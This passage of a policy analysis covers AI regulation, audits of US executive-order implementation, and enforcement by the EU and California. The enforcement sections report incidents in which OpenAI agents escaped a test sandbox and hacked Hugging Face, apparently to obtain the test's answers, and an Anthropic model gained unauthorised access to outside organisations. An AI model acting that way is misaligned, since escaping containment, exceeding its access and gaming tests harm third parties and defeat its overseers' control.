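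The mapping suggests that existing rules mostly regulate uses of AI. Ninety of the 127 prohibitions concern a use, and only 24 concern what a system can do. A quarter of the 101 documents govern a single sector, such as banking or elections, through regulators that already had authority over the companies involved. Only the EU and South Korea make any duty depend on a property of the model.

By contrast, bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would put binding duties on providers, including duties to test models and assess risks. None had passed by the end of July 2026, and two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its current form. So far, Leicht is right about what these countries have enacted.

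Whether duties on developers would work if more countries enacted them depends largely on what a company does when one market has stricter rules. Schwab and colleagues cite two opposing views. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra paperwork, which costs little. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so following them worldwide is cheaper than maintaining two versions. A database of legal texts can't show which view is right. The researchers also stopped collecting texts three days before the European Commission could begin to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, so their data don't show whether enforcement is as fragile as Leicht expects.

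### How reliable the coding is

The federal study depends on a language model's reading of 684 documents. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) described the pilot for MIT's project. According to CSET, whose researchers took part, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, and the team used it for the rest of the archive.

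Six documents may be enough to weed out a poor model, but they are too few to measure how often the chosen one makes mistakes on rare risks. By the model's own scores, 38 of the 684 federal documents mention AI that pursues its own goals. If someone drew six documents at random from that corpus, the chance that none of them mentioned the risk would be about

(1 − 38 ÷ 684)^6 ≈ 0.71

The test documents weren't a random sample of the federal corpus, but any set of six will contain few or no examples of a rare risk.

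The known errors lean towards overcounting. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model tends to find coverage where a text merely contains language about governance. Such errors would raise breadth and, if the model mostly gives these documents the "minimal" score, lower depth. Suppose that a fifth of the 332 documents listed for AI system security, or 66, don't really mention the risk and that all of them have the minimal score. Breadth would fall from 49 to 39 per cent, and depth would rise from 22 to 27 per cent. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the finding that most mentions are brief is more secure, because more than half of the 332 would have to be false before depth reached 50 per cent.

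Schwab and colleagues used language models more cautiously. Claude Opus located possible provisions and proposed codes for about four-fifths of the 587 records, and a researcher checked every field against the original text. This should catch plain mistakes, although a person who is shown a suggested answer may be inclined to accept it. The team also used machine translation for texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, and checked it by translating the results back. Each jurisdiction had one main researcher, so some apparent differences between countries may reflect how individual researchers coded, despite the shared codebook and the outside experts.

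Outsiders can check MIT's study more fully than Schwab and colleagues'. The texts in AGORA and MIT's scores for individual documents are public, so anyone can draw a random sample, code it by hand and calculate a kappa for agreement with MIT's scores. Schwab and colleagues have published their lists of documents, institutions and definitions, but they release the records of individual provisions behind the 22 per cent figure only on request.

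## Audits of whether agencies carried out their orders

Researchers at Stanford and auditors at GAO have gone through AI orders and statutes one instruction at a time, looking for evidence that agencies carried out each one.

### How a line-by-line audit works

The auditor splits the order into separate requirements, usually one for each "shall", and records the responsible agency, the deadline and what the agency must produce. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) applies this method to Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and identifies 150 requirements, led by more than 50 federal bodies.

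They also sorted the requirements into three types. A "time-boxed" requirement has a deadline, such as a report due within 90 days. An "open-ended" one specifies an action but no deadline. An "ongoing" one involves continuous effort and often uses a verb such as "prioritize". In Order 14110, 108 of the 150 requirements had deadlines.

The auditor then sets a standard of evidence. A loose standard accepts the White House's word, while a strict one requires the document itself or confirmation from someone else. With the standard fixed, the auditor searches for evidence, gives each requirement a status such as "implemented", "in progress" or "unknown", and repeats the search some months later. The usual summary figure is

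verified rate = requirements with sufficient public evidence ÷ requirements examined

The completion rate depends on how the auditor divides the order into requirements. GAO describes Order 14110 as containing "over 100 requirements", and the White House once listed 29 completed actions that Stanford researchers matched to 31 requirements. The rate also counts every requirement equally, so creating a working group raises it as much as issuing a rule that makes companies report to the government.

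### Three laws from Trump's first term

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, conducted the first audit of this kind for AI. In October and November 2022, they searched for evidence of whether agencies had met 45 requirements in two executive orders and a statute. They interpreted ambiguous wording in the agencies' favor.

| Law | Requirements | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown |
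|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859 on AI leadership (2019) | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Order 13960 on agencies' own use of AI (2020) | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

These counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper. Its text gives 11 implemented requirements, but its figure of 27 per cent fits 12. The headings "implemented" and "not implemented" also seem to be swapped in the printed table, since the text reports the opposite.

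The true rate could be anywhere from 27 per cent, if agencies carried out none of the 26 requirements marked "unknown", to 84 per cent (38 out of 45), if they carried out all of them. The audit therefore leaves the agencies' performance very uncertain, but it is good evidence that the public could not check most of it.

The statute had the worst record, although it ranks highest in legal force. Agencies missed all four of its requirements with deadlines, including an OMB memorandum on buying and using AI and a new federal job category for AI specialists. Six requirements are too few to conclude that agencies take statutes less seriously than orders, especially since most of the missed work fell to OMB and the Office of Personnel Management, but they do show that legal force doesn't guarantee implementation.

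Lawrence and colleagues also examined two duties that applied to many agencies at once. Order 13859 required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for how they would regulate AI. Five of the 41 agencies that probably had this duty published plans. It is uncertain exactly which agencies had the duty because the government had never published a list, and the researchers got no answer when they asked for one.

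The second duty, from Order 13960, was to publish an inventory of the agency's own uses of AI. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 168 (76 per cent) had no inventory of their own and did not appear in a parent agency's. Many of these bodies are small and may not have used AI, and no rule specified whether an agency with no AI uses had to file an empty inventory. Among parent agencies with more than 400 employees, 21 of 37 (57 per cent) had published no inventory. Even in the group with the best record, 47 per cent had not published one. The finding that many agencies failed to publish is therefore sound, but the exact rate depends on which agencies were required to.

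### Order 14110 after 90 days

The same research group then tracked Order 14110 while agencies were still carrying it out. A White House fact sheet had reported that 21 requirements due by the order's 90-day mark were complete. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) compared the fact sheet with public evidence available by February 8, 2024, eleven days after that mark.

The researchers marked a requirement "implemented" only if they found evidence outside the fact sheet that it had been fully implemented. The National Science Foundation's pilot of a shared computing resource for AI researchers easily met this standard, because it had a website and both agencies and private partners had announced it. A Department of Transportation working group did not meet it, because the researchers found no specific information about the group beyond the fact sheet.

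| Standard | Requirements that meet it | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| The White House reports completion | 21 | 100% |
| Outsiders can confirm completion or substantial progress | 19 | 90% |
| Outsiders can confirm completion | 11 | 52% |

All three figures describe the same agencies on the same date, so a headline with only one of them reflects the choice of standard more than the agencies' performance. The middle figure is the hardest to interpret because the researchers used "in progress" for tasks that agencies had partly finished, tasks whose progress was unclear, and tasks that needed continuing action. An agency could be exactly on schedule with a continuing task and still not count towards the 52 per cent.

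A task that hasn't been confirmed may still have been completed. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) reports that GAO separately checked 13 of the order's requirements on management and hiring that were due by March 2024 and found all of them fully implemented. GAO chose which requirements to check, so its findings don't validate the White House's whole list. But auditors who can question officials may be able to confirm work that leaves little public trace.

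Agencies sometimes have good reasons not to publish evidence that they carried out an order. Stanford HAI accepted that the Department of Homeland Security could not publish its assessments of how AI might endanger critical infrastructure, and that even naming the agencies that were late with their assessments might expose a weakness. It saw no similar reason for the lack of public evidence about the Transportation working group.

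The most important entry for an observer of frontier AI was the requirement that companies report to the Department of Commerce about their largest models. The department did not disclose what the companies had reported or the details of its dealings with them. The researchers marked the requirement "in progress" based on official statements and press reports. That status was fair, but readers could not tell from it whether the government was learning anything useful from developers.

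Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that, by 180 days, researchers could confirm 49 of the 69 requirements that the White House said were complete, or 71 per cent. The 69 appear to consist of the original 21 and 48 more that had since come due. If the 11 early confirmations still stood, the researchers had confirmed between 28 and 38 of the newer requirements, depending on how many of the other 10 early ones agencies had finished in the meantime. That is between 58 and 79 per cent, compared with 52 per cent in the first round.

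Comparing either figure with the 27 per cent for the earlier laws would exaggerate the improvement. The earlier audit included every requirement, whether or not it had a deadline. The checks at 90 and 180 days covered only tasks with deadlines that the White House had already reported as finished. Lawrence and colleagues had found that agencies' tasks with deadlines under the two orders were more often verifiable than those without.

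### Chief AI officers and compliance plans

Order 14110 and an OMB memorandum of March 2024 also required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a plan for complying with the memorandum. Wang and colleagues searched for both at 266 agencies, using public information up to October 20, 2024.

Only 80 of the 266 agencies (30 per cent) had named their chief AI officer on an official website, but 33 of the 35 largest had. Similarly, 30 of the 35 largest had published a plan or a written statement that they did not use AI, compared with 55 of all 266.

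The researchers compared the large agencies' 86 per cent with the 12 per cent that had published regulatory plans under Order 13859 of 2019. The two figures cover different groups of agencies, and OMB and a central government website had made the newer documents easier to find, but a jump that large probably also reflects a real improvement. All 24 of the biggest departments and agencies eventually published, five of them a few weeks late. OMB had issued its own memorandum under the 2019 order about 16 months late.

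The paper's evidence on the quality of compliance is more useful. Eighty-nine per cent of the named chief AI officers already had another senior job, such as chief information officer. About two-thirds of agencies had requested no money specifically for AI in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Department of Defense, which requested $435 million, those that did asked for an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office, enough for very few specialists. The 42 agencies that published full plans also differed in ways that an audit would miss if it checked only whether a plan existed. Twenty-five reported that they were writing rules for their staff's use of generative AI, 14 mentioned safeguards, and nine explained how the safeguards worked.

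### GAO's list and its unfinished recommendations

GAO's auditors can interview agency officials, but officials at OMB and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) declined to meet them for GAO's September 2025 report. OSTP commented in writing.

In that report, GAO identified 94 AI requirements in force as of July 2025, drawn from five statutes, six executive orders and three OMB documents. The list includes only requirements that had government-wide effects and still had work remaining, so it leaves out finished tasks and tasks for a single agency. It is a good starting point for an audit, but it is not evidence of performance because GAO did not assess how many of the requirements agencies were meeting.

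In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had completed four of them, and the other 16 agencies had completed none. Disagreement explains little of this, since only two agencies rejected a recommendation. The 11 per cent completion rate is evidence of how agencies performed, but it cannot represent AI requirements in general, because GAO made these recommendations where it had already found something undone.

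The report also shows how one late document can hold up many others. Agencies had to write plans for following OMB's guidance on AI, but OMB had not issued the guidance by the time of the 2023 audit, so none of them could comply. A line-by-line audit would record a failure at every agency, although OMB's delay caused them all. A tracker should therefore record which tasks depend on which.

### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

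The same problem affected the order that Trump signed on December 11, 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. He gave the largest role to the Department of Commerce, which had to publish an evaluation of state AI laws and name the "onerous" ones. According to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025), the list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information.

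Frontier developers would watch the second category in particular, since California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are largely disclosure laws. A leaked draft of the order had criticised SB 53 by name. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* reported that the White House removed that paragraph before the signing. The signed text therefore left Commerce to decide whether the law belonged on the list.

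Commerce also had to write a notice that would deny states with onerous laws the money left in the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program for purposes other than building networks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the consumer protection law it enforces overrides state rules on AI outputs. All three documents were due on March 11, 2026.

In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that the agencies had completed none of them, at least publicly.

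| Task | Responsible | Late April 2026 | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Attorney General | Done on January 9 | In place |
| Recommend a federal law | White House | Published in March | Up to Congress |
| Evaluate state AI laws | Commerce | Overdue | No sign of publication |
| Set conditions on broadband money | Commerce | Overdue | Still missing on September 30 |
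| Explain how consumer protection law applies | FTC | Overdue | Proposed on July 1, apparently not final |
| Consider a national reporting standard for AI | Federal Communications Commission | Not yet due | Waits for Commerce's evaluation |

The missing evaluation delayed at least two other tasks. The Federal Communications Commission's 90 days begin only when Commerce has identified the laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes the task force's sole mandate as challenging state AI laws. The task force had filed no lawsuits by March, in part because Commerce was supposed to refer laws to it first, as JD Supra's *March 2026* explains.

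The FTC came closest to finishing. An official told Axios in April that its statement would come out "very soon", and the agency released a proposal on July 1, sixteen weeks late. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* summarised the proposal's warning that companies risk deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement if they steer a model's outputs to comply with state laws. The public could comment until July 31, according to Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026).

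The proposal mentioned Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). By Stanford's standard this task is in progress, because Trump ordered a statement and this is only a proposal.

The broadband notice was due on March 11 and has slipped several times. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) called it delayed on March 10. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that Arielle Roth, who heads the Commerce agency in charge of the money, told a House subcommittee on June 30 to expect the notice "this summer".

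On September 3 the agency announced a plan to spend part of the remaining $21 billion on a new round of bidding to connect homes and businesses, but it left other uses to a future update (Neenan, 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). The next day it told reporters that that guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). On September 30, more than six months after the deadline, senators from both parties were still asking for it (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

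The same Axios article reported that White House staff had been calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed, which is evidence that these delays did not mean the White House had lost interest in stopping state laws. An audit of the order's tasks would miss those calls. Axios also noted that the agencies had little time to invent policies that would survive in court. States had been waiting for guidance on the broadband money for reasons unrelated to AI, so the AI clause may not have caused that delay.

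The order also did not stop states from legislating. In June, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI, though with narrower laws than before.

The Commerce evaluation also shows why an auditor needs to see the document itself. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* records that Commerce published the evaluation on its March 11 deadline and condemned SB 53, among other laws. More than a month later, Axios reported that Commerce had published no such evaluation. An auditor who relied on the wiki's entry would have marked the order's central task as complete and told California's developers that the federal government had singled out their state's law.

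### The unpublished framework under Order 14409

The testing framework for frontier models poses a different problem because officials say it exists but have not published it. It was due on August 1, 2026. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

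The next day, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington to review the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it and would show it only to companies that might take part. She called the text they reviewed the current draft and wrote that it was unclear whether it was final, which doesn't fit well with the official's account from the day before.

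Under Stanford's 2024 definitions, the framework's status as of August 4 would be "in progress". The companies' attendance is evidence from outside the White House that a text existed. It doesn't establish that the text was final or that it included everything Trump had asked for, such as a way for developers to help choose the trusted partners. A stricter auditor would enter "reported complete, not verifiable". Either entry should be dated, because it would change if the text were published or a participating company gave a detailed account.

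The secrecy goes further than the order requires. Trump told the agencies to classify the benchmarking process. Publishing a test of hacking skills could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But he did not tell the agencies to keep the terms of the voluntary framework secret. The White House could in principle publish the length of the access period, the agencies involved and the protections for companies' trade secrets without revealing any test questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that rules for such an important technology should not be both secret and voluntary. Forlini could not establish whether the reason for the secrecy was national security or a wish to avoid outside criticism.

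The government was dealing with developers before the August framework. In June, according to Forlini, it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they became available again. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave it early access to a cyber model in July. An audit that began with the framework would therefore date the government's involvement too late and miss the export controls, which were a far stronger measure than anything in section 3 of the order.

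*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) grouped the September White House accord with that month's other voluntary measures. The accord is a separate set of promises with published deadlines, and it doesn't count as delivery of the framework.

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine agencies' work on AI. The law firm expects questions about the evaluations, staff and independence of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. Committees can demand internal documents that Stanford's researchers could not have obtained, but members choose their targets partly for political reasons and may not publish classified answers.

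### Why agencies comply, or don't

Richard Neustadt argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that officials carry out a president's order without further prompting only when five conditions are met. They must be sure that the president personally wants it done, understand what it means, know that others are aware of it, have the means to carry it out, and accept the president's right to give it.

Several of the AI cases fit this account. Agencies could not be sure whether Order 13859 required them to produce a regulatory plan, because nobody had published a list of the agencies it covered. The broadband notice raises doubts about legal authority. Trump ordered Commerce to withhold the money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Lawfare explained that his order relies on reading the broadband statute as implicitly allowing officials to consider a state's AI policy when they judge its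 spending plans. Officials who doubt that a court would accept this reading have a reason to delay.

The evidence on agencies' resources is broader. Lawrence and colleagues report that Bolton, Potter and Thrower analysed 22,000 regulations reviewed by a White House office and found that vacant leadership posts, too few staff and heavy workloads made it harder for the president to advance priority rules. The study covered regulations in general, but staff shortages are probably worse in AI. By one estimate, less than 2 per cent of new PhD graduates in machine learning went into government in 2020, while 60 per cent went into industry.

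Outside attention may help. After the 2022 audit, Congress held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates, and Stanford HAI credited this pressure with some of the better reporting under Order 14110. That is plausible, but its effect is hard to separate from other changes. Biden's staff had written clearer tasks with named agencies and dates, and AI had become far more prominent. Stanford HAI also suggested in 2023 that some agencies had started on their tasks before the order, in which case a high completion rate would not show that the order changed much.

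### Delivered documents and their effects

An agency can satisfy a requirement without changing anything outside government. The Department of Energy was one of the five agencies that published a regulatory plan under Order 13859, but it wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and four planned regulatory actions. Both count as compliant, as do the National Science Foundation and NIST, which posted inventories showing no uses of AI. Lawrence and colleagues considered that answer questionable.

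Even the health department's more substantial plan was only a statement of intent. To learn whether hospitals or medical device makers had to change anything, an observer would have to follow the four planned actions until they became rules, and then check whether anyone enforced them. Similarly, the audit can mark the FTC's statement on state laws as complete if the agency finishes it, but a developer's legal position will depend on whether the FTC brings a case and whether a court agrees with its reading of the law.

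Some deliverables directly affect people outside government. The National Science Foundation's pilot offered computing power to researchers who would otherwise have lacked it, and outsiders could count the projects that received it. Order 14110's reporting requirement applied directly to companies. For tasks like these, an auditor can add a column for the first effect outside government, such as a grant awarded, a company's report received or a product withdrawn, and leave it blank until there is evidence of one.

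## Records of enforcement and litigation

Requests, investigations, orders, fines and lawsuits show whether anyone applies a rule to a company, which an observer can't learn from the documents that agencies deliver alone. These records are short for frontier AI because California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the EU could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

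### From legal powers to a final fine

Outsiders can look for seven steps, although an authority may skip some of them.

| Step | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Powers take effect | The authority may act from that date | Whether it will |
| Staff and budget | How many cases it could handle at once | What the staff work on |
| Request for information | Which companies and subjects interest it | Whether it suspects anyone |
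| Formal investigation | It suspects a particular breach | Whether the breach happened |
| Order | A company must change something | Whether the company obeys |
| Fine | The authority thinks it has proved its case | Whether a court will agree |
| Result on appeal | How a court reads the law | Whether other companies take notice |

The later steps are better evidence, but they can take years, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows. In the first nine months after it began to apply on May 25, 2018, authorities in 31 countries handled 206,326 cases, according to the European Data Protection Board. Eleven countries had imposed fines by then, worth about €56 million in total, but €50 million of that was a single French fine on Google. Anyone who judged the law by its fines in early 2019 would have been relying mostly on one case.

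| Company and country | First step | Fine | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, France | Complaints, May 2018 | €50 million, January 2019 | 8 |
| Twitter, Ireland | Inquiry, January 2019 | €450,000, December 2020 | 23 |
| British Airways, UK | Company reports a breach, September 2018 | £20 million, October 2020 | 25 |
| WhatsApp, Ireland | Inquiry, December 2018 | €225 million, September 2021 | 33 |
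| Meta, Ireland | Inquiry, August 2020 | €1.2 billion, May 2023 | 33 |

Most of the delay comes from procedure. The authority has to collect evidence, send the company its preliminary findings, read the company's defence and write a decision that will survive a court challenge. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters usually leads, and the others can object. When Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, other authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board made Ireland reconsider the amount.

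Fines can also be reduced after they are announced. In July 2019 the British authority said it intended to fine British Airways £183 million, nine times what the airline eventually had to pay. In November 2020 a German court cut a fine on the telecoms company 1&1 from €9.55 million to €900,000. A tracker therefore needs separate columns for the proposed fine, the imposed fine and the fine left after appeal.

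Under the AI Act, the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, which avoids disputes between national authorities. That should save time, but perhaps not much. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms, and its first fine under that law came two years after its first formal proceedings. It opened those proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025.

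If the first fine on an AI provider came eight to 33 months after the first requests for information in August 2026, it would fall between April 2027 and May 2029. Five well-known cases are only a rough guide, but they show that the absence of a fine by December 2026 is very weak evidence of whether an authority is strict or timid.

### The EU's first four months

The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models. It can also evaluate the models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It would normally start by requesting documents and information from the provider, a power described on its *Article 91* page. A provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine, even if its models comply with every other rule.

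A procedural regulation entered into force on August 10, eight days after these powers took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, it covers how providers must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a provider can see the file and answer preliminary findings before any fine. It also sets limitation periods. These rules are a modest sign of enforcement capacity, since a court could easily annul a fine if the Commission had denied the provider a proper hearing.

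The first requests went out on August 24. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complicated than the title suggests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed them to Euractiv the same week. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but Virkkunen did not say which companies had received them. The figure of over 30 recipients comes from a trade publication, Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

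A request sent to over 30 providers at once looks more like a survey than an accusation. The Commission sent similar requests to 17 companies on one day in January 2024, under the Digital Services Act (Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024)). By the end of April it had opened formal proceedings against only three of them, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. A broad request is therefore weak evidence against any one company, though it does show that the authority has started work.

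Requests about a specific incident are more informative. In October, Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews report, gives two summer incidents as the reason. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had reportedly volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. These requests may have been part of the August batch or followed it, so a tracker that lists them as a second round could count the same letters twice.

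Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research on a model before its release. According to OpenAI, the models in its test included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, so the exemption is a much stronger argument for the unreleased model. The answer could also depend on which versions were on sale in Europe, which the Commission declined to discuss, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German trade press article.

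The same article reports an unusually blunt statement from September 11. Asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". It is much easier for the Commission to describe this power than to use it against a popular American product and defend that decision in court.

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. That number overstates the Office's capacity to enforce, because it also funds research and promotes the use of AI. Better measures would be the number of staff who can test a frontier model and their budget for testing. As of early December 2026, no formal proceedings, orders or fines against providers of general-purpose models appear to have become public.

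### SB 53 and California's suit against OpenAI

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so an absence of penalty cases reflects the choices of that office. No such case appears to have become public so far. According to the National Law Review, private parties cannot sue over noncompliance. The exception is employees suing over retaliation, who can recover their lawyers' fees if they win.

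In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, California's AI safety law, by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group replied that if the commitments were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office would say only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws (Fortune, 2026). The allegation was a good test of SB 53 because the act mainly requires a company to follow its own framework. The public still doesn't know whether the office found no breach or never investigated.

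The Hugging Face hack then exposed a gap in the act. OpenAI had switched off safety filters to measure how well its models could hack. The models found an unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the hack fell outside the act's narrow definition of a reportable incident, which excludes this kind of safety evaluation.

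Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services agreed, telling a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI did notify the EU of the same hack under the AI Act, Euractiv reported, so an observer who compared only the number of incident reports could wrongly conclude that the summer was safer in California than in the EU.

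Attorney General Rob Bonta went ahead under other laws, announcing a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. That is quick compared with the GDPR cases, though a lawsuit is only a request for a judgment.

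The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two general statutes, neither of which mentions AI. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

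Under the first statute, Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant monitoring but provided neither. He says hundreds of agents carried out an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered his subpoenas with little beyond blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If that count is right, the investigation has uncovered information that SB 53's reporting duty did not make public. No court has yet tested these allegations.

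Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The spokesperson added that since the hack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

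The nuisance claim is probably the harder one to win. Hugging Face is one company, so Bonta has to persuade the court that the danger extends to the public. He argues that any service connected to the internet could be next. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. Local governments sued paint makers over lead in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 an Orange County judge rejected nuisance claims against opioid manufacturers. The lead case took 19 years to settle, which suggests this one could also be slow.

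Even if Bonta wins, the verdict may not clarify much about SB 53, because a win under general law wouldn't settle what the statute requires. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. The claims include deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade site for online marketing, and Florida needed no frontier AI statute to bring them. Boone counted at least eight states with suits over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. A state can evidently sue an AI company whether the state's own AI statute is strong, weak or missing.

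The choice of law may be a sign of weakness in SB 53, because an attorney general with a clear case under that statute would have a reason to include it. Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 to support his claim despite the complaint's caption, because "unlawful" practices under section 17200 can include breaches of other statutes. The most likely overlap is in statements about safety, since SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A ruling on whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading would show other developers how carefully they have to word their own frameworks.

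The suit is much better evidence about Bonta's office than about SB 53, because bringing it took staff, money and a willingness to fight one of the state's most valuable companies. The suit also changes the politics of SB 53. OpenAI opposed California's stricter 2024 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, but Mission Local reported that the company's leaders called for SB 53 to be strengthened after the hack.

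### The Justice Department against state laws

Federal enforcement, by contrast, has so far targeted state AI laws. The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, which Trump ordered in December 2025 to challenge those laws, had filed nothing by March 2026. In April the department joined a case that another party had already brought.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. The act required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to make disclosures and reduce the risk of discrimination. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claimed that the act violated the First Amendment by compelling speech, burdened commerce between states, was too vague, and denied companies equal protection of the laws.

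On April 24, the Justice Department asked to join xAI's lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. Its statement, *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, argues on equal protection grounds that the act made companies guard against unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department wanted the court to declare the act invalid and block it, according to PPC Land (2026).

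Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, declined to comment at the time, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Past cases suggest how a state would defend such an act. The Supreme Court held in 1971 that federal employment law forbids some practices with unequal effects even if nobody intended those effects, and Congress wrote that rule into statute in 1991. A state could argue that if the rule is constitutional for employers, it is also constitutional for AI developers. The department could cite Justice Antonin Scalia's 2009 warning that such rules may conflict with equal protection because they push employers to take race into account. The full Court has never decided whether they do.

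Against xAI's other claims, a state could point out that the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law in 2023 even though most of the affected farmers were outside the state. Courts also let states require businesses to disclose plain facts, but the Supreme Court took a narrower view of that power in 2018.

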